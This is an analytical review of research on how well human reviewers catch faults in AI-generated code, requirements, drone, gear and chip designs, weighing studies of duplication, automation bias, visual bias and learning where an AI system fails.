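All of these figures count what analysis tools flag, not what reviewers miss. A team that runs the same analysers before review can remove many of these problems before a person sees the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) raises a related problem with studies of finished code, which leave out errors that someone fixed before saving the change to the project.

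Analysers also can't tell whether a function does what the team needs, which is where reviewers matter most. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and found that functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, were one of the two most frequently reported categories.

### Duplicated code and polite reviews

A reviewer can also miss a fault because it isn't in the change. If an agent writes a new function that does the same job as an existing one, the new code may be correct, but a later fix to one copy will leave the other broken. To notice the duplication, the reviewer has to know or search the rest of the code base.

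Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a language model to score each new function's similarity to every existing function in the project, and kept the highest score in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.287 for AI agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

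These are similarity scores, so they don't mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. Each score is a maximum, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds a single function. The paper doesn't adjust for this, so agents may score higher partly because they add more functions.

The paper also reports that reviewers were more neutral or positive about AI-generated pull requests, and suggests that plausible code made them less cautious. The data don't show that reviewers respond more favourably to more redundant code.

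The redundancy scores come from crewAI alone, while the comments come from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. The paper does not test whether more redundant pull requests received warmer comments, and it gives no significance test for the difference in tone. Its classifier, trained on general English text, detected both more joy and more sadness in comments on AI pull requests.

Tone is also a poor measure of detection. A reviewer can politely ask an agent to delete a duplicate, and may see no point in getting angry with a machine. To support the claim, someone would have to identify the duplicates and count how often reviewers mentioned them. Huang, Chen and colleagues do provide moderate evidence, from one project, that agents repeat existing logic more than people do.

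### A fault that reads well

In an invented example, a programmer asks an AI system for a function that averages the pressure readings from a pump. The sensor sometimes fails to record a reading, and Python represents the gap as `None`. The system supplies this function and a test:

```python
def mean_pressure(readings):
    """Return the mean of the recorded pressures, in bar."""
    recorded = [r for r in readings if r]
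    return sum(recorded) / len(recorded)

def test_skips_missing_readings():
    assert mean_pressure([2.0, None, 4.0]) == 3.0
```

The names are clear, the description matches the request, and the test passes because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. But `if r` discards zeros as well as gaps. For the readings 2.0, 0.0 and 4.0, the correct mean is 2.0 but the function returns 3.0, so a pump that has stopped for a third of the time looks healthy. The function also crashes if the sensor recorded nothing.

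The test runs every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. An analyser would probably not flag `if r`, since it is ordinary Python. To catch the main fault, the reviewer has to know enough about pumps to ask whether zero is a real pressure. Once she asks, the fault is obvious, and `if r is not None` fixes it.

### Spinellis's argument

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faults like this are especially hard to catch when a machine wrote the code. When a programmer changes unfamiliar code without AI, he says, her change will fail if she doesn't understand the code, so her understanding gets tested. But when she reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed the automated tests, nothing checks whether she understands it.

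The reviewer therefore has to judge her own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research showing that people do this badly. He adds that language models write code that looks right even when it is wrong, and that automation bias makes people check it less. He offers no data on AI-generated code, so each step of his argument needs to be tested separately.

A programmer who used to write code and now approves an agent's no longer has to prove that she understands it. This is less useful for comparing two kinds of review, because someone reviewing a colleague's pull request that has passed the tests has never had to prove that she understood it either. The colleague, however, probably had to understand the code to write it, whereas an AI-generated change can reach the reviewer without anyone having understood it. More then depends on the review, even if it is no harder to do.

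Practitioners say they don't treat passing tests as enough to approve AI-authored code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% reported needing more evidence before approving AI-authored pull requests than human-authored ones. Respondents relied less on test coverage for AI-authored changes, and 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for them, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes.

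If Spinellis is right about how badly people judge their own understanding, this shift is worrying, because it means reviewers rely less on tests and more on their own confidence. The same respondents more often chose to rewrite part of any non-trivial logic themselves to check it, which is more reassuring because it largely restores the missing check. However, these are all self-reports, and in the label experiments reviewers' stated trust poorly predicted what they did.

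**Overestimating one's own understanding.** Spinellis cites research that asked students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and he says only that the finding could well apply to code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises a more direct result, from an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This fits the argument, but they were writing code rather than reviewing it. Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are more at risk, but he gives no evidence for this from code review.

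There is decent evidence that older AI models wrote more uniform code than people did. Improta and colleagues measured how well a simple statistical model could predict each symbol of the code from the ones before it. When names and values were replaced with placeholders, human code was the least predictable in all three programming languages tested.

However, uniform code hides faults only if reviewers would otherwise have used irregularities to find them. In signal detection terms, sensitivity falls when faulty and sound code look more alike. There is slight evidence that irregularities could help, since less predictable human code had slightly more defects (a correlation of about 0.06 in Python, after allowing for length). An odd-looking passage was therefore a very weak warning sign. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the correlation in Python was negative (−0.18 and −0.14), because their most predictable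 code was boilerplate with recurring problems. A reviewer who skims familiar-looking code would then skip some of the places where flagged defects are most likely. But the correlations are small, the models are old, and many of these defects are minor.

Spinellis also claims that a reviewer can often catch a human mistake by thinking differently from its author, while an AI system's mistakes are disguised. Gao and colleagues, however, cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which most respondents found the bugs in AI-generated code easy to identify. The difficult ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes that people make. The pump function is an example, since a tired colleague could easily have written it. But respondents can only describe the bugs they found, so the survey can't rule out a kind of fault that nobody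 noticed.

If automation bias makes reviewers check code less when they believe a machine wrote it, they should accept more wrong changes when the code is labeled as AI-generated. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tests this prediction with an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked developers to accept or reject code revisions. The label had no statistically supported effect, but code complexity did. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex.

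This is evidence against the automation bias step, at least for small revisions that a developer can accept with one click. The experiment varied the label separately from the code, so it doesn't test whether AI-generated code is harder to review. The complexity result suggests a simpler explanation for some missed faults, which is that high intrinsic load could make reviewers worse at spotting errors, whoever wrote the code. The older models' functions were less complex than human ones, so their faults might even have been easier to spot. That advantage shrinks as models write longer functions and agents submit larger changes.

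Spinellis's most convincing point is that AI-generated code lacks an author who understands it. The claim that the code's fluency hides faults is plausible but largely untested, and automation bias did not appear in the one experiment that closely bears on it.

### Detection rates

None of these studies or the label experiments directly tested Spinellis's conclusion. A direct test would be an artefact experiment that scored both hits and false alarms.

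The closest figures for comparing reviews of AI-generated and human-written code are the share of bugs fixed in the study by Tang and colleagues and the share of jFreeChart patches judged correctly. But participants in the first study reviewed no human-written code, and the jFreeChart experiments included no patches from a modern language model. The difference between the two figures would also be meaningless, because fixing a bug is a different task from judging a patch.

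Sensitivity and criterion also can't be calculated from these figures. The share of bugs fixed doesn't measure false alarms. The share of patches judged correctly counts rejected bad patches and accepted good patches together, so a suspicious reviewer and a trusting one can get the same score. The design used by Singh and colleagues avoids this problem. Running it with real AI-generated and human-written revisions, each with its natural faults, would help considerably in measuring the artefact effect.

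### Claims from vendors

Companies that sell software tools have made stronger claims. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes New Relic's survey of US technology companies. Leaders rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code at review, but the survey found that the AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as peer-reviewed human code.

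New Relic sells software for monitoring programs in operation, so it benefits from the conclusion that review can't catch these faults. The article doesn't explain how the critical problems were counted. The comparison is also flawed, because most teams said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line, while the human code had been through peer review. Code that nobody has read closely will fail more often, however easy its faults are to see. The figure may therefore mainly show the effect of skipping review.

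CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, looked at pull requests instead. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* says gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-generated changes, and security problems were up to 2.74 times as common. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, pull requests with an AI co-author had about 75% more logic and correctness findings, and readability problems were more than three times as common. CodeRabbit has an interest in showing that AI-generated code needs more review, but its error-handling figures fit the suggestion by Improta and colleagues that models leave out checks.

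New Relic's leaders praised the clean structure of AI-generated code, while CodeRabbit found it much less readable than human-written code. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the code looks tidy on its own but breaks the conventions of the project around it, which CodeRabbit says is common. A leader who glances at a change could miss the broken conventions that a reviewer who knows the project would catch.

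Both companies' numbers could be accurate without AI faults being much harder to spot. Suppose that 100 human-written changes contain 20 serious faults and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 8 get through. If 100 AI-generated changes contain 35 faults, 75% more, then 14 get through at the same catch rate. For 16 to get through, twice the human number, the catch rate only has to fall to 54%. Most of the gap here comes from the larger number of faults in the AI-generated changes. A company could check its own case by tracing failures in operation back to the changes that caused them, and comparing only AI-generated and human-written changes that a reviewer had read.

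## Reviewing AI-generated mechanical, systems and chip designs

A code reviewer usually reads a change line by line, but a mechanical engineer takes in much of a drawing at a glance because most parts resemble ones she has reviewed before. If a pump bracket is an L-shaped plate with a diagonal rib, she already knows roughly where the stress will peak, and she looks there first.

### Reviewing by recognition

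Chip designers work in a similar way. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, describe designer intuition as a mix of experience, pattern recognition and physical principles that lets an engineer foresee bottlenecks before running any formal tool. Some of this intuition is rules of thumb. If a circuit misses its target clock speed, the designer looks for long paths to break up with extra registers, which hold a value between steps. If it uses too much power, she looks for blocks whose clock can stop while they are idle.

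In Sweller's terms, an experienced reviewer can treat a standard four-rotor drone as a single element. If the arms differ in length and the rotors sit at different heights, she has to work out the centre of mass, the airflow between the rotors and the force on each arm, and hold them all in mind because each affects the others. The unusual layout therefore has a higher intrinsic cognitive load, even if it has no more parts. This is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured it in design review.

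A reviewer who lacks the time for that work can reject the design because it looks wrong, or accept it because it did well in simulation. Either decision could be a mistake. Reviewers probably face this choice more often with some AI tools than with others. A program that searches for shapes that perform well in simulation can easily arrive at an unconventional layout, whereas a language model that writes requirements tends to produce text that looks normal.

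### Strange-looking drones

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how people choose between AI-generated drone designs. They ran two studies at one US university, the first with 29 students who flew or built drones as a hobby and the second with 127 students from a second-year engineering design course. Each participant worked on three design problems, with 2, 8 and 16 designs to choose from. One brief asked for a wildfire-monitoring drone that could hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg of equipment and stay steady in a crosswind.

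Participants chose the best drone for each problem three times. They had an interactive 3D picture of each drone, its performance figures (a table and a radar-style plot), or both. A flight simulator produced the figures, which included hover time, maximum lift, weight and cost. Xu and colleagues defined the best drone with a standard method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal one. The table gives the combined results of both studies. A "conventional" drone is symmetrical about its centre and has its body and all its rotors on one level.

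| Drones to choose from | Chose the best drone: picture / figures / both | Chose a conventional drone: picture / figures / both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% / 97% / 64% | 89% / 3% / 36% |
| 8 | 1% / 48% / 30% | 82% / 34% / 44% |
| 16 | 1% / 41% / 24% | 89% / 11% / 46% |

Participants did best with the figures alone, and adding the picture made them worse. With only the picture, they did far worse than someone guessing at random, who would be right 50%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the time. (The percentages imply 160 people instead of the stated 156, but four extra people can't have produced this pattern.)

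Hobbyists, despite their experience, also did worse when the picture was added to the figures. In the two-drone problem, the published test statistics imply that their success rate fell from 93% to 59%, while the engineering students' fell from 98% to 66%. The hobbyists' drop in the 16-drone problem was not significant, but with only 29 people, this is weak evidence that the picture had no effect.

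The two-drone problem provides the clearest evidence. The better drone had its rotors on a different level from its body. It cost $657 and could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kg, while the conventional drone cost $845 and could hover for 212 seconds and lift 27 kg. Of the 155 people who chose the better drone from the figures alone, 55 switched to the conventional one once they could also see the picture.

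Some participants switched because they thought asymmetrical drones would be harder to maintain or manufacture. One conceded that a drone had the best statistics but said, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another kept the strange-looking drone because it beat the alternative on every measure and its odd design might have advantages.

The doubters had some justification. The instructions warned that the drones might not work in reality and asked participants to consider factors the simulator had left out. None of the figures described behaviour in a crosswind, so a participant who cared about it could judge it only from the picture. Xu and colleagues accept that the pictures may have conveyed real information about vibration or servicing that their simulator omitted, but suggest that they may also have biased people towards familiar shapes. The experiment can't distinguish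 between these explanations because nobody built and flew the drones.

In all three problems, the best drone was unconventional. If pictures only made people favour conventional shapes, they would lower scores here but raise them in problems where a conventional shape was best. Until someone tests such problems, the result is good evidence that pictures push people towards conventional designs, but weaker evidence that pictures make people worse judges.

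The scoring is also debatable. It gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift counted for half the score in every problem, whatever the brief emphasised. In the 16-drone problem, the drone scored as best could lift 241 kg and cost $1,584, while the conventional drone that many people preferred could lift 154 kg and cost $806. A fire department that needs to carry 10 kg might reasonably choose the cheaper drone.

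Xu and colleagues suggest that people did worse with 8 or 16 drones because the comparisons exceeded their working memory. That may be true, but the studies did not measure cognitive load. The problems also differed in their drones and requirements, and a guess is less likely to be correct when there are more options.

They recommend that design tools show fewer options at once, let engineers hide the pictures, and perhaps show the numbers first and add the pictures later. Showing the numbers first may help less than they hope, because participants seem to have answered each problem in a fixed order (picture, numbers, both), so the 55 people who switched had already studied the numbers alone. But those people had seen the picture first, and a reviewer who started with the numbers might be more likely to stick with them.

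The studies compare ways of showing a design. Every drone was AI-generated and every participant knew it, so the studies can't reveal a label effect or an artefact effect. Picking the best of several designs is also a different task from finding the faults in one. Still, a reviewer who distrusts unusual shapes will probably raise more false alarms on sound but unusual designs, and an AI tool that produces many such designs would make those false alarms more common.

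### Requirements that look expert

The opposite problem can occur in systems engineering, the work of defining what a complex product must do and making its parts fit together. Much of its output is text. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated text with expert text for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that finds and destroys threats such as landmines. A team of systems engineers had written the Bulldog documents as a teaching case for the US Department of Defense.

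Topcu and colleagues divided these documents into about 52 passages and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude to write each one from a general description of the vehicle. They then scored the similarity with MAUVE, a program that compares the statistical distributions of two sets of text. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. With short instructions, every model scored 0.000. Adding detail about the content made almost no difference. When the instructions also fixed the length of each answer, the scores rose to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for Claude.

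The paper's abstract concludes that state-of-the-art algorithms can't tell the AI text from the expert text. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on one algorithm that had barely more than the 50 passages it needs. A score that rises from 0 to 0.99 mainly because the answers became the right length is also weak evidence of engineering quality.

The more useful half of the study is a close reading of Claude's highest-scoring set. Two people independently coded how each passage differed from the expert version, and a third combined their findings into three failure modes. The table gives an example of each. In these documents, the "threshold" is the minimum acceptable value and the "objective" is the target.

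| Failure mode | Expert text | Claude's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature requirements | The vehicle must comply with environmental laws and treaties | It must operate from −20 to +60 °C, and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
| Unsubstantiated estimates | Each vehicle costs $0.60 million (threshold) or $0.50 million (objective) | Each vehicle costs $383 million or $351 million |
| Overspecification | The vehicle is available for use more than 80% or 95% of the time | It runs for 96 or 336 hours without resupply |

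A Capability Description Document records what users need before anyone fixes detailed requirements, but Claude often went straight to the requirements. One passage gave a temperature range that had no source in the instructions and mentioned "adverse weather" without setting limits for it. An engineer who accepted the passage might design for the listed conditions and overlook others that matter, such as salt water.

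Topcu and colleagues found premature "shall" statements in over half of Claude's answers to 35 questions of this kind. They don't give the same figure for the experts, whose passages on cost and transport also use "shall". The example is also a little unfair because the prompt named the attribute only as "Environmental". The experts took this to mean protecting the environment, while Claude's answer was about coping with the weather.

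**Unsubstantiated estimates.** Claude gave a cost of $383 million for one small ground vehicle, which is more than an F-35 fighter jet costs. When asked separately for the total cost of owning the fleet, it gave a threshold of $25 million, about one-fifteenth of its figure for a single vehicle. The experts' figure for the fleet was $3.5 billion. The prompt didn't contain the information needed to calculate either of Claude's numbers, but Claude gave both without a warning, in the correct format and with the financial year attached.

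Claude's figure of 96 hours is an example of overspecification. Nothing in the vehicle's mission calls for it, though it sounds reasonable. Claude named the three quantities from which the experts calculate availability (time between failures, repair time and delivery delays) but didn't connect them to the 96 hours. In another passage, the experts required a 95% chance of detecting a mine, while Claude required the vehicle to protect people, infrastructure and information from attack, accidents, natural disasters and disease, which no test could confirm.

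Topcu and colleagues say that these failures could be hard to detect, but they didn't give the documents to any reviewers. Difficulty probably varies a lot between the examples. Anyone who has bought a military vehicle would notice the $383 million figure. The 96-hour figure is more dangerous because both it and the sentence around it are plausible, so a reviewer can only find the problem by asking where the number came from. The coders also knew they were reading AI-generated text, so a label effect may have made them stricter.

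Topcu and colleagues did find some good passages. Claude summarised the vehicle's purpose acceptably. The experts required only that the vehicle fit a standard shipping container, whereas Claude listed ways to move it by sea, air, road and rail. The researchers thought this list might help designers consider shocks and vibration early.

### What later models have changed

Topcu and colleagues point out that newer models had replaced the ones they tested by the time their paper appeared, and they expected the newer ones to do much better. Nobody seems to have repeated the Bulldog comparison with a current model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In software, Improta and colleagues found that older models' behavior poorly predicted a newer one's output. In chip design, Lee and colleagues report that successive models have improved at writing circuit code.

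A better model should produce absurd costs less often, since catching them only requires detecting a conflict between two of its own numbers. Missing context is harder to fix. If the prompt omits how long the vehicle must operate without resupply, no model can determine it. The best possible output is then a question to the user or a figure marked as a guess.

There is some evidence that invented details still get through. *Scaffolding the Transition from Student to Engineer* (Monroe, Scheideler and Diamond, 2026) describes a course in which about 120 final-year engineering students used AI tools in team projects for real clients. Several teams reported that the AI had invented technical standards. One team's project plan contained AI-generated safety tasks that were physically impossible on its budget, and other students committed to long task lists without checking that the work was necessary.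 The instructors sent back several drafts that contained unverified AI content and found none in the final reports. The paper is an early report on one course, has no comparison group, doesn't name the models and gives no error rate.

### Circuits without a precedent

Lee and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford make the strongest claim about unfamiliar designs. When a person has designed a circuit, they argue, a reviewer can trace the reasons behind it, compare it with known layouts and recognise patterns from years of experience. An AI agent rewarded only for correct function, speed, low power and small area has no incentive to follow conventions that people recognise. It may find circuits no engineer would have thought of, which is part of the attraction, but the usual ways of validating a design then stop working, and reviewers have less reason to trust the design.

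This claim is expert opinion. The paper gives no example of reviewers misjudging an unfamiliar AI-generated circuit and reports no measurements of reviewers. The drone studies give the claim some support because participants treated unfamiliar layouts differently, but they were students choosing drones rather than professionals validating chips.

A good reply to the argument, much of it supplied by Lee and colleagues themselves, is that chip design has unusually strict automatic checks. Equivalence checking proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit behave the same. Timing analysis shows whether signals arrive soon enough, and design rule checks show whether a factory can make the layout. None of these checks depends on whether the circuit looks familiar, so a reviewer who can prove that a strange circuit matches its specification doesn't need to recognise it.

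The reply works only for requirements in the specification. Suppose an AI system designs the circuit that decides which of four processors may use a shared memory. A formal tool can prove that the circuit never lets two in at once. But if nobody has specified that every processor must eventually get a turn, the tool will pass a circuit that leaves one waiting forever. A reviewer who recognises a standard take-turns design knows without thinking about it that every processor gets a turn. With an unfamiliar circuit, she has to think of checking for this herself. Familiar designs therefore protect engineers who forget to write down a requirement, which formal checks can't do.

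Checks also leave engineers to judge whether a timing margin is reasonable, whether the tests cover enough unusual cases and whether they can safely waive a broken design rule. Lee and colleagues say that much of the knowledge behind these judgements exists only in engineers' heads. They also report seeing AI systems write both a design and its tests, despite the long-standing practice of keeping the two separate. The same misunderstanding can then appear in both.

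A small case study shows both the value of simulation and this weakness. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an AI agent design simple processors module by module, with an engineer approving each fix. The modules passed their own tests. After the agent assembled them, a system-level test compared the whole processor, cycle by cycle, with a software model of what each instruction should do. This test exposed mismatches between modules in how an instruction was encoded or how many bits a value had.

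A reviewer reading one module at a time could easily have missed these mismatches, since each module made sense alone. Simulation exposed them without anyone needing to recognise a pattern. However, the agent had also written the tests, so if it had misread the instruction set in the same way for both the design and the tests, the error could have gone unnoticed. The processors followed well-known designs, so the study doesn't show how well simulation finds errors in a novel one.

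Lee and colleagues want designers to write more comprehensive checks and explain unfamiliar circuits. An agent's account of its choices might supply some of the missing rationale, if the account is accurate. Lee and colleagues' argument is most convincing where requirements are incomplete and least convincing where a formal check covers the property in question.

### Deferring to the top suggestion

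The drone participants often overruled the simulator, but some engineers in a gear-design study accepted whatever the AI ranked first. Ataei, Matejka and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, asked ten people to design the cheapest gear train that would meet a wind turbine's requirements. Two were gear designers with more than ten years of industry experience in computer-aided design, and the other eight had 3 to 10 years of design experience.

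Each participant spent ten minutes with each of two interfaces to the same AI model. "Explore" generated many complete gear trains for the participant to compare. "Copilot" built one gear train step by step, suggesting the next part and showing a percentage for each possible position. Three people met all the requirements with Explore and one did with Copilot, although most said they would prefer Copilot for daily work. Participants' confidence in their designs didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces (3.5 out of 5 for Explore, 3.1 for Copilot).

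One participant using Copilot said he didn't know much about gears and would trust the AI's first choice. Another said Copilot reduced "that cognitive load in your brain" and that choosing a gear hadn't involved much thinking. One of the two experienced designers also took the top suggestion. When the model then gave several positions the same percentage, he became frustrated that it didn't indicate which was best, instead of using his own judgement.

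Participants did not always defer. Even that designer sometimes passed over a first choice because it would add needless complexity. Another participant, the only one to succeed with Copilot, rejected a first choice because it was too expensive. The other experienced designer said he had "zero confidence" that the gears could transmit the required torque, because the tool hadn't given their load ratings.

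These remarks fit automation bias but are weak evidence of it. Ataei and colleagues didn't report how often people accepted the top suggestion, and they planted no bad suggestions, so nobody knows whether accepting it was usually a mistake. The participants were also designing, not reviewing. The comment about cognitive load is still a useful warning. A tool can lower the load by doing tedious work, such as making the gears mesh, or by letting the engineer stop thinking about whether the gear is right, and both would get a good score on a workload questionnaire.

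People deferred to the AI here but resisted it in the drone studies, possibly because a drone's shape gave participants something to compare with their expectations, while a participant who knew little about gears had only the ranking. The tasks differed in too many ways to tell whether this explanation is right. Engineers may need safeguards against doubting the AI too much when they have strong expectations and trusting it too much when they have none.

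### What should carry over from software

No experiment in civil, structural, aerospace or control engineering seems to have measured reviewers' cognitive load on AI-generated designs or the share of faults they miss. The drone studies come closest to aerospace, but they measured neither. For now, figures for these fields have to come from studies of software review, and some of those findings will apply better than others.

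Findings from software review are safest to apply to chip design. Engineers describe most digital circuits in code, which they can review in the same kinds of tools as software, so a label, a prompt or a long change should affect reviewers in similar ways. Systems engineering documents are also text, but engineers can't run a requirement to see whether it fails. Mechanical and structural drawings differ most from software.

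The effect of complexity that Singh and colleagues found should apply in all of these fields, because its likely cause, limited working memory, is not specific to code. The effect may be stronger in mechanical design, where one change often affects many properties of a part, as with the wall of the pump bracket.

Seeing the prompt should help here too, perhaps even more. Many of the Bulldog faults were details with no source in the instructions. A reviewer who has the instructions could mark every number that appears only in the output and ask for its basis. She would catch the 96 hours as easily as the $383 million, but this check wouldn't reveal a requirement missing from both the instructions and the output.

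Labeling a design as AI-generated will probably make mechanical engineers look at it for longer, as such a label did with programmers reviewing code. But that increase was measured on short pieces of Python, so it is not a sound basis for planning engineers' time. How much engineers say they trust AI will probably predict their effort as poorly as it did for programmers.

The kinds and rates of fault found in generated code won't carry over to mechanical designs. A drawing can't have a buffer overflow, and a language model's rate of security weaknesses in Java can't be used to estimate how often a shape generator produces a part that will crack. Reviewers' errors may differ too. If Spinellis is right, fluent code leads reviewers to accept bad work, and the Bulldog text raises the same concern. The drone studies suggest that with generated shapes, reviewers may also reject good work because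 it looks strange, and a company that counts only missed faults would never notice those rejections.

Software reviewers can rely on automated tests when a change is too large to read closely. A mechanical reviewer can run a stress simulation, but it covers only the loads and materials that someone put into it, and a physical prototype may take weeks. If she skims a large design, the errors she misses may go unnoticed until someone builds the part.

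Finally, a software company can often patch a fault after release, but Lee and colleagues note that correcting one in a manufactured chip is exceptionally expensive. The same is true of a bridge or a batch of castings. Reviewers in these fields should therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer faults.

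## How much of an agent's reasoning a reviewer needs to understand

A colleague who designed the pump bracket can tell the engineer reviewing it why it has a rib instead of a thicker wall, and whether he checked the vibration. She can ask the same questions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input, but its answers may have little to do with how it arrived at the design. Does she need to know how it got there, or can she just check the bracket?

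### What a human author supplies

Gonçalves and colleagues describe a reviewer's understanding with a model by Stanley Letovsky, who studied how programmers read code. In this model, the specification is what a change is for, the implementation is what the code does, and the annotation links each goal to the code that serves it. A reviewer can work out the implementation from the code alone, but for the specification and annotation, reviewers relied heavily on what other people had written. They used the title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews, the team's issue tracker in 11 and the written discussion in 10. In a fifth of the sessions, they also had to look up other pull requests for context.

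An author also knows which options failed. One reviewer accepted a change because it solved the problem without creating extra work later, although he didn't think it was better than his own idea. An author who has already tried a reviewer's idea can save her from proposing it. If she asks an AI agent why it rejected a thicker wall, it can produce a plausible reason even if it never considered making the wall thicker.

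Reviewers also leave some parts of a change to the author or to another reviewer, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the group's shared understanding can matter more than any one reviewer's. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may have no group to rely on.

### A plate that passes its check

In an invented example, an AI agent designs a steel plate that sticks out from a wall like a shelf. The plate is 60 mm wide (b) and 20 mm thick (t), and it carries a force of 2 kN (F) at a distance of 300 mm from the wall (L). The bending stress is highest at the wall:

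6FL/(bt²) = (6 × 2,000 × 300)/(60 × 20²) = 150 MPa

The steel yields, or starts to bend permanently, at 250 MPa, so the plate passes with a safety factor of about 1.7. The reviewer can do this calculation in a minute without knowing anything about the agent.

However, the agent assumed a static load, and the real load goes on and off once a second. Steel can crack under a repeated load at stresses far below its yield strength. Suppose the plate is welded to the wall, such a weld lasts 2 million cycles when the stress varies by 71 MPa, and its life is inversely proportional to the cube of that variation. At 150 MPa it lasts 2,000,000 × (71/150)³, or about 212,000 cycles, which is about two and a half days.

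The stress calculation is correct, but it shows only whether the plate will yield. A full specification would have given the number of load cycles, and the reviewer would then have checked for fatigue. The line "load assumed static" in the agent's output would also have been enough, because she could have checked that assumption against the machine.

A reviewer can understand an agent's design at three levels, each with its own cost.

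| What the reviewer understands | Cost | Benefit for the plate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the design meets its requirements | One short calculation here, but hours or days for a complex product | Confirms that the plate won't yield; reveals the fatigue problem only if the specification mentions cycles |
| Where this system tends to fail | A record of its past faults, which may go out of date when the model changes | Prompts her to ask about fatigue, if the agent has made this mistake before |
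| How the agent reached the design | Reading a trace that may be much longer than the design | Reveals the static load if the agent wrote it down; may reveal nothing if the agent never considered another kind |

### Catching errors from the results

There is some evidence that a person can catch an agent's errors by knowing the subject well. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents, and records who introduced and who caught each error. The person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one crystal structure at the expense of another, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. The person also noticed that the agents had calculated orientations from data without valid peaks. Someone who knows what a sensible result looks like can catch both errors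 without knowing why the agents made them.

In the three experiments, the person made 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections by catching errors that others had introduced. In the first and third, the lead agent caught about as many errors from others as the person did. These percentages count only corrected errors, so they can't show how many errors everyone missed.

The person also made mistakes about what the agents were doing. In one experiment, the person told the agents that no data existed yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. A reviewer needs to know which results exist, even when judging only the results.

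This kind of checking probably works less well for a drawing, because an X-ray experiment keeps producing measurements that can look wrong, while the plate looks fine until it cracks.

### Learning where a system fails

A reviewer who knows that an agent tends to assume static loads can check every load and spend less time on the rest of the design. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people can learn such patterns. Online workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI adviser called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer and earn nothing. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

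The workers did learn when Marvin's failures followed a simple pattern. One worker faced a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Workers earned less when the pattern had two parts (for example, red squares and small circles), and generally when the objects had more visible features. They could still learn the pattern when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted it. But when Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near half.

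These results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. The workers also found out immediately whether each decision was right, while an engineer who approves the plate may not hear about the crack until months later, if at all.

The number of errors matters too. In a version of the game where Marvin was right 80% of the time, workers saw about 15 errors in 75 rounds. If an engineer reviews ten designs a week and one in twenty contains a wrong load assumption, she would need 30 weeks to encounter 15 of them, even if she recognised every one. Ten engineers working at the same rate and pooling their findings would need three weeks.

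### Do people use what they have learned?

More recent experiments with language models suggest that people notice how often a system fails but are worse at working out where. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, depending on the group, and its failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

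The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents would have made sense. Their bids therefore fell much less than the success rates alone would justify. This may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted their skill.

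The average bid did not differ significantly whether the errors fell on simple or complex diagrams (23 cents against 25). People may still have noticed the pattern. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average would not show this.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. An engineer who has watched an agent get fifty stress calculations right might therefore also trust its assumptions about loads, although correct calculations are poor evidence that those assumptions are right.

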